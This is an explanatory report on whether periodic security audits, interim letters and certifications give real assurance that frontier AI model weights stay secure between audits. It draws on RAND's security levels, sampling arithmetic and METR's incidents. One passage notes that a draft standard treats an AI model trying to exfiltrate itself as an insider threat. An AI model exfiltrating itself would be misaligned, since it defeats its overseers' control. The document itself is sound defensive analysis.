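# Can periodic third-party audits give credible assurance of frontier model weight security between audits?

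## What protecting model weights requires and what an audit can claim

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns during training. A large language model has billions of them. Anyone who has the weights, the architecture (the fixed structure the numbers fit into) and enough computing power can run the model. Companies that develop the most capable models, known as frontier models, mostly keep the weights on guarded servers and sell access over the internet, so customers can send questions and get answers without touching the files. Security engineers call it exfiltration when someone copies the files off those servers without authorisation.

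Many people outside frontier AI companies have a stake in whether model weights stay secure, but almost none of them can check. The companies therefore point to audits, in which an outside firm examines their safeguards and writes a report. The report covers a past period, but customers, investors and regulators read it later, sometimes much later, and want to know whether the weights are secure now. What they can learn depends on which safeguards weights need and on which of several quite different claims they take the report to support.

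### Why nobody can recall a stolen copy

Frontier models are expensive to train but cheap to run. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training but still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

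A theft also leaves the original weights in place, so the developer's service keeps running. The thief can make further copies and keep them where the developer has no power to search. A company can make a stolen password useless by changing it, but it has no comparable remedy for stolen weights. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. It cited press coverage of a Meta language model that leaked online in 2023 and of a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in 2024.

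The developer's safeguards do not prevent misuse of a stolen copy either. Filters on prompts and responses, usage logs, and staff who ban abusive accounts all operate outside the model, so they do not apply when a thief runs the weights on private machines. Other safeguards are trained into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests, but whoever holds the weights can train that tendency away.

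The evidence for this comes mostly from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Microsoft and NVIDIA warned in a joint paper that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the files, as Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reported. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, called the safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Safeguards on a stolen model are unenforceable for the same reason, but a developer who chooses to publish weights can test the model with that in mind. According to the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a thief could also redistribute the unrestrained version at scale, which would let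 people without the original attacker's skill misuse it.

The size of model weights helps the defender. RAND cited estimates in the terabytes for GPT-4, and most people who work with a model don't need to read the raw files. By contrast, an engineer can memorize an architecture and leave with it. The same is true of research know-how, which a later RAND report on protecting algorithmic insights noted is spread across code, documents, conversations and people. Weights can be kept in a few places with few access points, which an auditor can inspect.

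### RAND's attack vectors, attackers and levels

Most of the vocabulary in this field comes from the 2024 RAND study. Sella Nevo and five co-authors interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior security staff at frontier AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways an attacker can get closer to the weights. Many are routine concerns for any security team, such as unpatched software, stolen passwords, a badly configured server, or a forgotten copy of the weights in a less secure place. Others run through suppliers or the specialised software on which AI models depend. Several barely involve computers, such as bribing or extorting an employee, planting a candidate among the job applicants, or breaking in with weapons. They found that attackers had already used the vast majority of the 38 in the real world.

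The study sorts attackers into five classes, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), by the resources behind an operation. Drawing on expert input, it scores from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack vector is for each class against an average technology company with ordinary defences. Eight vectors were rated likely infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for state-level attackers. Each Security Level should hold against the matching class of attacker, SL1 against OC1, SL2 against OC2, and so on. A protective measure generally first appears at the level where the vector it counters scores above 1 for the matching class, though the lists were adjusted on expert advice.

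| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of measures new at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random without choosing a target | Multifactor authentication, access logs, best-effort encryption of the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or do not single out the company | Weights on servers only, logs of all sensitive interactions, mandatory external reviews |
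| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make copying hard, approval by several people, two independent security layers |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups, which can mount more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on the rate of output, practice attempts to exfiltrate the weights, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

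No security level guarantees that weights will not be stolen, and an auditor has to take the hedges in the definitions seriously. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart most" standard state operations, while SL5 requires only a plausible claim that the system can do the same against top-priority ones.

A company also cannot make up for weakness in one category with strength in another. Excellent defences against malicious code do not protect against a bribed administrator. If a less secure copy of the weights exists, an attacker can take that copy instead of attacking the main store. Every audit has a system boundary, the list of systems, sites and teams that it covers. A clean result for the main store does not show whether weights on a research cluster outside that boundary are secure.

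RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3, but they disagreed on fundamentals about SL4 and SL5. At one extreme, some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker. At the other, some thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. An auditor cannot settle this disagreement. If an auditor confirmed that a company had every measure on the SL4 list, both groups could accept the finding and still disagree about whether the weights are safe.

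### From levels to controls that an auditor can test

Auditors test controls, because nobody can directly test whether a system would likely thwart a crime syndicate. A control is a specific safeguard with a clear criterion for whether it is in place. Examples from a separate RAND guide to AI security include encrypting the weights and granting access to them only by role and privilege.

The 2024 study did not provide a set of controls in this sense. It offered its lists of measures to inform security teams and described them as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Two publications from 2026 bring the levels much closer to being auditable. Both build on SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains and many high-security organisations already use.

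RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published in August, covers the middle of the scale. It adapts 262 controls from the NIST catalogue to counter organised cybercrime and insiders, and addresses 31 attack vectors that RAND's researchers rate as highly feasible. RAND's 2024 measures for the same level give examples of the safeguards involved. Authorised staff work with the weights only through a software interface that reduces the risk of illegitimate copying. Sensitive operations need approval from more than one person. The security team frequently compares its systems with a reference configuration, or "gold image", to catch unauthorised changes. An auditor can check all three safeguards by examining design documents, approval records and the results of the comparisons.

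RAND expects that putting the 262 controls in place would take a company six to 12 months. A company that started from nothing on the day of publication would finish between February and August 2027, and an auditor could begin to observe how the full set works over a period only after that. Companies that already had many of the controls would finish sooner.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of a standard for the top of the scale. It was written on behalf of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort whose named contributors include security chiefs and engineers from Anthropic and OpenAI. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. It also counts an AI model that tries to exfiltrate itself as a kind of insider, but contains no measures specific to that case. The design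 centres on Weight Enclaves, which are isolated sections of a network that has no connection to the outside world. Each enclave occupies a single facility, and only machines inside an enclave can access the weights directly.

The draft sets out concrete controls. For example, dual authorisation (AC-3(2) in NIST's numbering) requires two people to approve critical operations, and for operations on weights at least one of them must hold the highest internal clearance. Under the rule for authorised software (CM-7(5)), an enclave blocks all code by default and runs only programs that have passed testing and carry a cryptographic signature, so engineers cannot type commands interactively where the weights are held. Prevention of exfiltration (SC-7(10)) relies on hardware that limits how much data can leave an enclave per second.

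The cap limits how fast weights can be copied out, even if nobody notices the attempt. Copying a hypothetical two terabytes of weights takes about 27 minutes over a link of 10 gigabits per second, but about 185 days under a cap of one megabit per second. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) similarly aims to stretch a covert theft from minutes and hours to days and years. The method assumes that the weights are far larger than the legitimate output that has to cross the boundary, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that a company for which this does not hold needs other controls.

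The same control calls for exfiltration tests, in which the company checks whether data can get out, but the draft leaves their frequency to the company. A company could comply by testing every night or once a year, and the difference would matter a great deal to someone relying on an audit report eight months after the audited period. By contrast, the draft requires background screening of staff to be renewed every 13 to 18 months, depending on their clearance.

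The draft, version 0.1, covers only measures that need years of preparation, such as buildings and chips, because the Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. In 2024, RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was not yet possible. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), companies could now use proven technologies to build SL5 facilities for running finished models, if they accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Training and research, which the Task Force also wants to protect, expose the weights to far more people and to code that keeps changing.

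Other bodies are also writing control sets. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) contains assessment procedures for auditors of companies that develop models, and NIST is preparing adaptations of SP 800-53 for AI systems, according to the National Law Review. The lack of anything to audit against, a fair complaint in 2024, is becoming less of an obstacle, but having a control set doesn't settle what an auditor's finding justifies believing.

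### Four claims about weight security

An audit is an independent examination of stated controls. It produces an audit report, the auditor's written conclusion about those controls at one date or over a stated period. SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates are common products of audits. The purpose of an audit is assurance, meaning justified confidence in a claim for people who cannot check it themselves. NIST's guidance, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, bases assurance on evidence that a safeguard is in place and is strong enough.

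The gap period is the time between the end of the audited period and the date a reader relies on the report. If an auditor examines the year to 31 March and a customer relies on the report on 15 November, the gap period is seven and a half months. Even a new report has a gap period, since auditors need time to finish their work after the audited period ends.

A company that advertises independently audited weight security might mean any of four things:

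- The controls are well designed, so that they would stop the attackers in question if they worked as described.
- The controls worked during the audited period.
- The controls work today.
- Nobody has stolen the weights.

Good design is the easiest of these to examine, because an auditor can read the policies and inspect the configuration on a single day. How useful the finding is depends on which attackers the design is meant to stop. Even a flawless SL2 design leaves insiders out of its threat model, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks to a system at that level. Readers therefore learn little from being told that a system was audited unless they are also told the security level.

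To show that controls worked throughout a period, an auditor needs records from the whole period. For example, engineers might bypass a well-designed dual-authorisation rule during a late-night outage, and only logs and approval records from that night would reveal it. With enough such records, an auditor can reach a well-founded conclusion about how the controls worked in the past.

Last year's records cannot show on their own whether the controls work today. NIST warns, in testing guidance that Thiergart and colleagues also reproduce, that upgrading or replacing applications, operating systems and firmware may damage existing controls. Still, a company whose controls held for 12 months is more likely to keep them working in the 13th than a company with no record. How much more likely is hard to say in general, and it probably varies a great deal between controls. A hardware cap on bandwidth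 stays in force until someone physically changes the equipment, whereas a list of people with access to the weights may change every week.

The claim that nobody has stolen the weights is of a different kind, because it covers every copy at every moment since training. If an access control fails one night in June and the company repairs it the next morning, a new audit of the controls in November would find nothing wrong. But anyone who copied the weights that night would still have them. In much of security, a prompt repair restores the earlier state, but with weights it only prevents later thefts.

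RAND's feasibility scores concern a single operation, and RAND points out that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. In an invented example, if each of 50 independent attempts had a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 64 per cent. The weights can therefore still be stolen over a model's lifetime even if the defence stops nearly every attack.

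A company may also not know that its weights were stolen. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* reports that most advanced, persistent intrusions go undiscovered for years, and that many of the national security experts consulted said the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An honest statement that a company has found no evidence of theft is therefore much weaker than it sounds, and its strength depends on how hard the company looked and with what tools. A history without known theft is also little evidence that the controls worked, because weights can survive a year of broken controls if nobody tries to take them.

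Periodic audits produce evidence about how controls are designed and how they operated in the past. People who rely on these audits usually want to know, between audits, that the controls still work and that no copy of the weights has left the company's control. How much of that can they justifiably infer from the audit report, perhaps with a management letter covering the months since, and how much requires evidence gathered during the gap?

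## How a periodic security audit produces its report

Technology companies often answer customers' questions about security with a System and Organization Controls (SOC) 2 report. Independent accounting firms write these reports under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A Type II report covers how controls worked over a period of months, while a Type I report covers only their design at a single date.

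Auditors restrict who may use these reports, so outsiders rarely see a complete one. QuesTek's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 2)* (2026) is an exception. QuesTek sells materials-science software, and the report covers its platform from 1 March 2025 to 28 February 2026. The company does not develop frontier models, but its auditor worked under the same AICPA standards that would apply to a SOC 2 examination of a frontier model developer.

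### Management's description and assertion

The audited company writes the first documents. QuesTek's management described the servers, software, staff, data and procedures behind its platform and listed the controls that protect it. Management also signed an assertion that the controls were suitably designed and had worked throughout the year. The AICPA's *Attest Engagements* (2016), an older version of the rules, defines an assertion as any declaration about whether the subject matter conforms to the selected criteria. The auditor examines whether the assertion is correct.

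Management selects the criteria too. The AICPA publishes them in five categories (security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy), and QuesTek chose security alone. The criteria are broad. One requires a company to authorise, test and approve changes to its systems, and QuesTek listed seven of its own controls under it, such as code review by someone other than the author.

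Two model developers could therefore meet the same criteria with very different protection for their weights. The criteria also do not correspond to RAND's Security Levels, so a reader cannot learn from the auditor's opinion alone which attackers the controls would stop. Companies can add criteria from other sources. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Illustrative Type 2 SOC 2® Report* (2023) shows how an auditor can report on the Alliance's cloud security criteria in the same document. In principle, a developer could ask its auditor to report on RAND's 262 controls for SL3 in the same way.

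### The system boundary and the period

Management's description also sets the boundary of the system being audited. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, handles confidential information from AI companies. Its *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) covers the production version of its evaluation platform, including the data stores and the management of passwords and keys. It excludes non-production accounts and developer sandboxes, where engineers try things out. If a model developer drew its boundary the same way, the auditor would not examine a copy of the weights in a researcher's sandbox.

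Suppliers are often outside the audit's boundary as well. QuesTek rents servers from Amazon and Microsoft, and its auditor did not examine either company's controls. The auditor's conclusions hold only if those suppliers protected their data centres and destroyed old hardware properly. QuesTek's management reviews the suppliers' audit reports at least once a year, but each of those reports has a gap period too. Someone who wants assurance about weights in a rented data centre may therefore need to combine several reports covering periods that end on different dates.

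SOC reports typically cover six to 12 months, according to *What Are Bridge (aka Gap) Letters*, a guide from the American audit firm Linford & Co. Some cover shorter periods, such as Iterative's *SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2024), which covers 9 September to 9 December 2024. If a company reviews its list of authorised staff every quarter, an auditor examining a three-month period may have only one review to check.

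### How the auditor tests controls

QuesTek's auditor used four methods: inquiry, observation, inspection and reperformance. Suppose a security engineer at an AI company compares the weight files' access log with the list of approved staff every week. An auditor could ask the engineer how the comparison works (inquiry), watch one (observation), read the records of earlier comparisons (inspection), or redo one from the old log and list (reperformance). Only reperformance would be likely to expose an engineer who had signed the record every week without looking at the log. Linford & Co warns that inquiry or a walkthrough alone is not enough to test all controls.

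Some controls go untested because nothing happens during the audit period that calls for them. QuesTek hired no contractors during the year, so its auditor could not test whether new contractors accepted the security policies. An AI company's procedure for cutting off all access to the weights in an emergency could go untested for the same reason, although a reader of the report might care more about it than about any routine control.

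When a control operates often, auditors usually test a sample of cases. Linford & Co gives the example of a company with 389 employees who must all attend security training. The auditor starts with 25 of them. If one missed the training, the auditor expands the sample to 40. If a second employee missed it, the auditor expands the sample to 60. After a third miss, the auditor concludes that the control did not operate effectively. A control can therefore pass with two failures in a sample of 60.

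A sample of 25 is customary but not universal. In 2023, Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, reviewed the sampling methods of seven large firms. Its *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* concerns audits of financial statements, where firms also test controls. For a control that operates several times a day, the firms' samples ranged from 10 to 60, and two firms moved from 25 to 40 if they planned for one failure. Wolters Kluwer's *Sampling theory* gives 30 as the usual figure for a daily control. The seven firms would test less frequent controls far fewer times, with two to four tests for a monthly control and one to three for a quarterly one.

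### What a sample of 25 days can miss

To test a control that should operate every day, such as an automatic check that only approved staff can read the weight files, an auditor might pick 25 days at random from a year and examine the record for each. If the control failed on only one day that year, the chance that the sample includes that day is 25/365, or about 7 per cent.

If several days failed, the auditor's chance of finding at least one is one minus the chance that the sample misses them all. The sample leaves out 340 of the 365 days, so the first failed day is left out with probability 340/365. If it is, the second is also left out with probability 339/364, and so on. For seven failed days, multiplying the seven fractions gives about 0.61, so the auditor has a 39 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. With 30 failed days, the chance is 89 per cent. The table repeats the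 calculation for the smallest and largest samples in the FRC's range.

| Days sampled out of 365 | Control failed on 1 day | Control failed on 7 days | Control failed on 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 18% | 58% |
| 25 | 7% | 39% | 89% |
| 60 | 16% | 72% | more than 99% |

A sample of 25 will therefore usually catch a control that was broken for a month but miss one that was broken for a night. Auditors take this into account when they choose the sample size. *Attribute Sampling* (2011), an appendix from the inspector general of the US housing department (HUD OIG), recommends at least 25 items for 90 per cent confidence with a "tolerable exception rate" of 10 per cent. An auditor who finds no failures in 25 items can be fairly confident that the control fails no more than one time in 10, which for a daily control is about 36 days a year.

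In many audits, it is sensible to tolerate some control failures. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for audits of American public companies, notes that a payment with no recorded approval may still have been properly authorised. Errors in the accounts are ordinarily rarer than failures of the controls meant to prevent them. Theft of weights should also be much rarer than failures of access controls, because somebody has to attempt it while the control is down and get past any other defences. But a company can usually correct a wrong payment later, while it cannot recover copied weights. An insider who knows when a control is down can also time the theft for that period.

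Even a large sample can miss a short lapse. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching a single failed day, the auditor would have to examine 329 of the 365 days. At that point the auditor might as well examine them all, which may take little effort if the control leaves a log that software can read. QuesTek's auditor examined every security incident ticket from the year.

The way the auditor picks days also affects which lapses the audit finds. Linford & Co describes systematic sampling, in which an auditor takes items at a regular interval. Examining every 14th or 15th day of the year catches every continuous lapse of 15 days or more, whereas a random sample of 25 days misses about a third of 15-day lapses. But an insider who works out the pattern knows which days won't be examined. Auditors may also use block sampling, such as taking the five most recent events, which provides no evidence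 about the rest of the year.

The example assumes that the auditor looks at individual days. For automated controls, auditors often check the configuration once instead. QuesTek's auditor tested its daily backup control by inspecting the backup settings. If a setting is correct and nobody has changed it, the auditor can learn a good deal about the whole year from one inspection. But the auditor would need a reliable change history to find out that an engineer had switched off a limit on outgoing data for a week and then restored it.

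The calculation also assumes that an auditor who looks at a failed day recognises the failure. The PCAOB includes the risk of missing it in "nonsampling risk", which remains even if the auditor examines every item. An approval record with two names on it looks fine even if one engineer used both accounts. The records may also be incomplete. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor who confirms the debts recorded in a company's books cannot find unrecorded debts this way. Similarly, an auditor who compares logged access to the weights with approvals will not find access that bypassed the log.

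These chances apply only to days within the audited period. QuesTek's auditor could not have sampled 1 March 2026 or any later day, however large the sample.

### Exceptions, the opinion and reasonable assurance

When a test shows that a control did not work as described, the auditor records an exception. QuesTek's auditor recorded several. The company had missed its own deadline for fixing 917 of 932 high-severity vulnerabilities and 45 of 46 critical ones. Two of the four former employees in the auditor's sample kept access longer than the one business day the company allows. One of six high-risk systems accepted weaker passwords than company policy permitted.

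The auditor nevertheless issued an unqualified opinion (one without reservations), concluding that, "in all material respects", the description was accurate and the controls were suitably designed and operated effectively throughout the year. Such an opinion addresses whether the controls together were good enough for the company to meet its commitments to customers. It doesn't certify each control, and the auditor has to judge whether an exception is serious enough to change the overall conclusion. QuesTek's auditor did not explain that judgement in the opinion.

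Readers who care about weights may judge differently, because unpatched software is a routine way into a system and a former employee with a working account is an unsupervised insider. Access controls also fail disproportionately often. In a benchmarking study of SOC reports, KPMG (2024) found that system access accounted for 8 per cent of controls but 17 per cent of exceptions. Anyone relying on a report for weight security should therefore start with the detailed test results for access controls, which are more informative than the opinion and are missing when a company shares only the opinion.

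QuesTek's management blamed the late fixes on an outside IT contractor that had stopped sending monthly reports and later closed down, and the lingering accounts on a gap between one IT employee's departure and the next one's arrival. Management wrote that it had since hired a new contractor and changed its procedures. The auditor had found that the controls failed but did not test these explanations or remedies, so a customer who read the report in June 2026 had only management's word that the controls now worked.

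The auditor's conclusion is meant to provide "reasonable assurance". According to Safari Books Online's *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements*, a guide to the AICPA standard for examinations, the auditor seeks reasonable assurance that the subject matter is free from material misstatement. Thomson Reuters, summarising the standard wording for financial statement audits, describes this assurance as high but not absolute, with no guarantee that the audit will detect a material misstatement. Reasonable assurance does not correspond to a fixed percentage. Auditors choose confidence levels for individual samples, such as the 90 per cent above, but they do not combine these into a probability that the opinion is correct.

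In a SOC 2 report, "reasonable assurance" applies at two levels. The auditor obtains reasonable assurance that the controls worked, and the controls provide only reasonable assurance that the company met its commitments. The controls can therefore fail to stop an attacker even if the auditor assessed them correctly.

### Events after the period and breaches

QuesTek's auditor signed the report on 11 June 2026, 103 days after the audited period ended. Auditors do take account of events in such an interval. The PCAOB's *AT Section 601 paragraph 50*, a rule for examinations of legal and contractual compliance that applied until the end of 2016, required the auditor to consider relevant events that came to the auditor's attention before the report was issued. If a company discovered in April that an intruder had been inside its network since January, and the auditor learned of it, the auditor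 had to consider the intrusion before signing the report in June. But considering such news provides much less assurance than testing whether the controls worked in April.

The auditor's limited attention to the controls ends once the report is out. Linford & Co points out that the auditor has tested nothing since the audit period ended, so it does not know whether controls have materially changed, and that any interim letter comes from the company's management. QuesTek's auditor warned about projecting its conclusions into the future, since "controls may become inadequate because of changes in conditions" and compliance may deteriorate.

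A company can advertise an audit well after the period its auditor tested. Under an AICPA notice reproduced in Iterative's report, a company may display the SOC logo for 12 months after the date of its SOC report. QuesTek's report was signed in June 2026, so it could display the logo until June 2027, more than 15 months after the last day covered by its auditor's tests.

An unqualified opinion does not rule out a breach during the audited period either. QuesTek's management stated in its description that no significant incidents had affected its services. The auditor's opinion covers that description, and the auditor inspected the incident tickets. But there would be no ticket for a theft that nobody noticed. A theft can also happen outside the system boundary, or succeed even if every control worked as designed.

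METR's experience shows that a clean audit report can be accurate even if incidents follow. In its Type I report, the auditor found the controls on the evaluation platform suitably designed as of 1 August 2025. In March 2026, as METR (2026) disclosed, attackers broke into a cloud server that a researcher ran personally and stole a key that gave access to public AI models. A flaw in an app on the server had silently switched off its login check. Over three weeks, the attackers used about $600,000 worth of credits before METR traced the unusual usage to the server.

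Around early May, METR accidentally exposed a database query tool to the public internet. The database was supposed to contain only data from non-sensitive models, but some sensitive model data had ended up there by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. Attackers had probed the tool in passing, but METR believes they obtained no non-public data from it, and that neither incident exposed sensitive information to attackers.

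These incidents don't show that the auditor was wrong. The auditor's opinion covered the design of controls on one day seven months earlier, and the researcher's personal server was not part of the audited platform. But a security team at an AI company could make both mistakes with model weights. It could put a credential on an unapproved machine or leave a sensitive file in a less protected store, and a Type I report would give readers little warning of either.

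### Type I reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates

A Type I engagement begins like a Type II, with management's description, assertion and choice of criteria, but the auditor does not test how the controls operated over time. METR's auditor concluded that the controls would provide reasonable assurance if they operated effectively on 1 August 2025, but did not determine whether they did. It signed the report on 16 December, 137 days later. Companies with new controls can use a Type I report to show customers how the controls are designed before there is a record of operation to test.

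ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for information security management systems, the policies and processes an organisation uses to identify and deal with security risks. A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body, which follows a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. In stage 1 of the initial audit, the auditors review the company's documents and readiness. In stage 2, they examine whether the company has put the system into practice. The company must correct any major failing before it can receive a certificate.

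The certificate lasts three years. The certification body conducts surveillance audits at least once a calendar year, the first within 12 months of the decision to certify. These audits need not cover the whole management system, but the auditors assess the full system again for recertification before the certificate expires. As with SOC 2, the company defines the scope.

A certificate's expiry date marks when the company must recertify, but the latest outside evidence comes from the last audit visit. A certificate with two years left is therefore not necessarily more current than a SOC 2 report on a period that ended eight months ago. The certificate also lacks a list of tests and exceptions like the one in QuesTek's report, so an outsider has less evidence for judging how well the controls worked. Certification bodies can suspend or withdraw a certificate between visits, and their rules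 require certified companies to report promptly anything that may affect compliance. If a company switches off a control the month after a surveillance audit and doesn't report it, the certification body may not find out until the next visit.

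## Interim letters and what they add to an audit report

A customer who reads an audit report months after the audited period ended can ask the company what has changed since. Companies often answer with an interim letter, also called a bridge letter or gap letter, in which management makes a statement about its controls during the gap. Management can write this letter much faster than an auditor can complete an audit, so customers don't have to wait for the next report. The letter's value as evidence about the security of model weights depends mainly on what the signatory checked before signing and the consequences of making a false statement.

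### What a letter contains

Linford & Co, an audit firm, suggests that management use an interim letter to state which period the last SOC report covered, list any material changes to its controls since then, and confirm that it knows of no others. The firm also suggests that management remind customers of the controls they have to operate themselves, ask them to read the full report, and make clear that the letter does not replace it. The AICPA's guidance on SOC reports sets no requirements for interim letters, and Linford & Co has seen some so simple that they did not meet customers' needs.

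A letter about "material changes" can also be true yet omit a failure that matters for weight security. An engineer might switch off the check on who may read the weight files for one night and restore it in the morning. When management writes the letter a month later, the controls are the same as in the audited period, so management could honestly report no material changes. The wording suits lasting changes, such as a new supplier or a reorganised security team, better than brief failures.

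Interim letters usually cover three months at most, because they grew out of financial auditing. In Linford & Co's example, a SOC report runs to 30 September 2021 and a customer's financial year ends on 31 December, so the report covers nine months of that year and the letter covers the other three. Service companies end their audit periods early because their customers' auditors want the reports before the year-end. If customers need a letter for longer than three months, Linford & Co advises the service company to reconsider its audit period instead.

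Someone worried about stolen weights still needs assurance after the audited year ends. QuesTek's audited year ended on 28 February 2026, but its auditor didn't sign the report until 11 June. A three-month interim letter starting on 1 March would have covered the period only to 31 May, 11 days before the report was signed.

### Who signs it

Salesforce, which sells business software, signs and releases bridge letters at the end of March, June, September and December, according to *SOC 1 Bridge (Gap) Letter*, a page for its Data Cloud product. It does not write letters for other periods or for individual customers. The letters accompany only its SOC 1 Type II reports, which concern controls relevant to customers' financial reporting. Salesforce offers none for SOC 2, the report a customer would read for security.

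An AI company could adopt the same schedule for an audit of its weight security. If the audited year ended on 31 March and a customer relied on the report on 15 November, the latest letter would date from 30 September. The customer would have management's statement for the first six months after the audited year and nothing for the last 46 days.

Interim letters do not extend the auditor's opinion into the gap between audits, although Salesforce describes its letters as providing "assurance coverage" for that period. The auditor does not sign the letter or attest to the design or operation of controls during those months, as Linford & Co explains, so readers have only the company's word.

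Nobody outside the company examines management's statement in an interim letter. An audit begins with a similar statement, but the auditor then examines it. In METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025), for example, the assertion that the auditor examined was made only "to the best of our knowledge and belief".

Some interim letters may come from an audit firm. A customer called kpryce described one in *SOC 2 Type II FY26 Auditor vs. Bridge Letter Auditor Mismatch*, a post on the support forum of the login company Auth0. The letter appeared to come from the audit firm Schellman, although Ernst & Young had audited the controls. A reply attributed the mismatch to a change of auditor and called the letter official. Neither poster described any tests behind it. An audit firm's name on a letter is reassuring only if the firm did some work on the gap period, so a customer who receives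 such a letter should ask what the firm examined.

### How much a clean letter should reassure

A hypothetical example helps show how much evidence a clean letter, one that reports no problems, provides. Suppose 1,000 AI companies each have a 5 per cent chance of a serious control lapse during the gap period, so about 50 of them have one. Suppose also that management discloses every lapse it notices.

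If management notices half of all lapses, 25 companies disclose one and the other 975 send clean letters. Of those 975 companies, 25 have a lapse that management missed, so a reader with a clean letter should put the chance of a lapse at 25 in 975, or 2.6 per cent, down from 5 per cent.

If management notices only a tenth of lapses, five companies disclose one and 995 send clean letters. Of those 995, 45 had a lapse. The chance that a company with a clean letter had a lapse is therefore 4.5 per cent, compared with 5 per cent before the letter, so the reader has learned almost nothing.

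In general, if *p* is the estimated chance of a lapse before reading the letter, and *d* is the share of lapses that management notices and discloses, the chance of a lapse given a clean letter is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). The table gives the result for two values of *p*, again with invented numbers.

| Share of lapses noticed and disclosed | Chance of a lapse after a clean letter, if it was 5% before | Chance of a lapse after a clean letter, if it was 20% before |
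|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5% | 18.4% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 11.1% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 2.4% |

The letter is therefore informative only to the extent that the company detects lapses and discloses them. Detection and disclosure count equally in the formula. If management notices half of all lapses and discloses half of those, a clean letter lowers the chance of a lapse from 5 to 3.8 per cent. A reader usually can't tell from the letter which row applies. Companies with poor monitoring probably also have more lapses, so two letters with identical wording could leave the chance of a lapse at 0.5 per cent for one company and 18.4 per cent for another.

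Management can honestly fail to notice a breach, as when attackers used METR's stolen key for three weeks before METR traced them. If METR's management had signed a letter about the researcher's server in the second week, it could have reported in good faith that it knew of no problem. The attackers also ran up large charges that METR could notice, but a thief who copies weights and runs them elsewhere creates no such bill.

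A letter that reports a lapse is much more useful than a clean one, because the reader learns that something went wrong and can ask about it. Companies with bad news may prefer to send no letter. A fixed schedule like Salesforce's helps because customers can see when a letter is missing. If a company writes letters only on request, a refusal could mean that there was a lapse, that its lawyers are cautious or that its compliance team is busy.

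### What auditors do when a report is old

Auditors of financial statements often face the same gap. A client may use an outside provider to run its payroll, for example, and the period covered by the provider's latest SOC report may end months before the client's year-end. The auditor then has to decide how much more evidence it needs about the provider's controls.

*AS 2201*, the PCAOB's American standard for auditing public companies' controls over financial reporting, ranks inquiry lowest of the four methods of testing and states that "inquiry alone does not provide sufficient evidence" that a control is effective. An interim letter is in effect a written answer to an inquiry.

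If a significant time has passed since the tests in the provider's report, the standard calls for additional procedures. It does not define "significant" in months. The auditor first asks the client's management whether it knows of changes at the provider, such as new staff, different reports or processing errors. The auditor then considers how long the gap is, how important the provider's work is, and whether any errors or changes have come to light. If the risk is high enough, the auditor can:

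- evaluate the checks that the client's management carried out,
- obtain specific information from the provider,
- ask for the provider's auditor to do more work, or
- visit the provider and test the controls itself.

The international standard, ISA 402, is similar. Its New Zealand edition, the External Reporting Board's *Audit Considerations Relating to an Entity Using a Service Organisation* (2011), requires auditors to evaluate how much time has passed since the provider's controls were last tested. Auditors may extend the tests over the remaining months or test the client's own monitoring of controls. If the provider's tests fall entirely outside the client's financial year, auditors cannot rely on those tests to conclude that the controls are working unless they carry out other procedures.

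These rules protect readers of financial statements, but the same reasoning applies to weight security. If an audit tested controls up to March, none of its tests cover how those controls are working in November. A good record makes it more likely that the controls still work, but an auditor following ISA 402 would not conclude that they do from that record alone.

The External Reporting Board's text also covers clients that keep no independent records of what a provider holds for them. When the provider confirms a balance, it is only repeating its own records, so the auditor cannot treat the confirmation alone as reliable evidence. An AI company's customers are in a similar position because they have no records of their own about who read the weights to compare with management's statement about access.

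When an auditor has tested a client's control partway through the year, the PCAOB allows inquiry alone to cover the remaining months in some low-risk cases. The auditor considers the control and its earlier results, the strength of the earlier evidence, the time left and the possibility of significant changes. A hardware cap on outgoing data might qualify a month after a successful test, but a list of people with access to the weights probably would not, because it may change every week.

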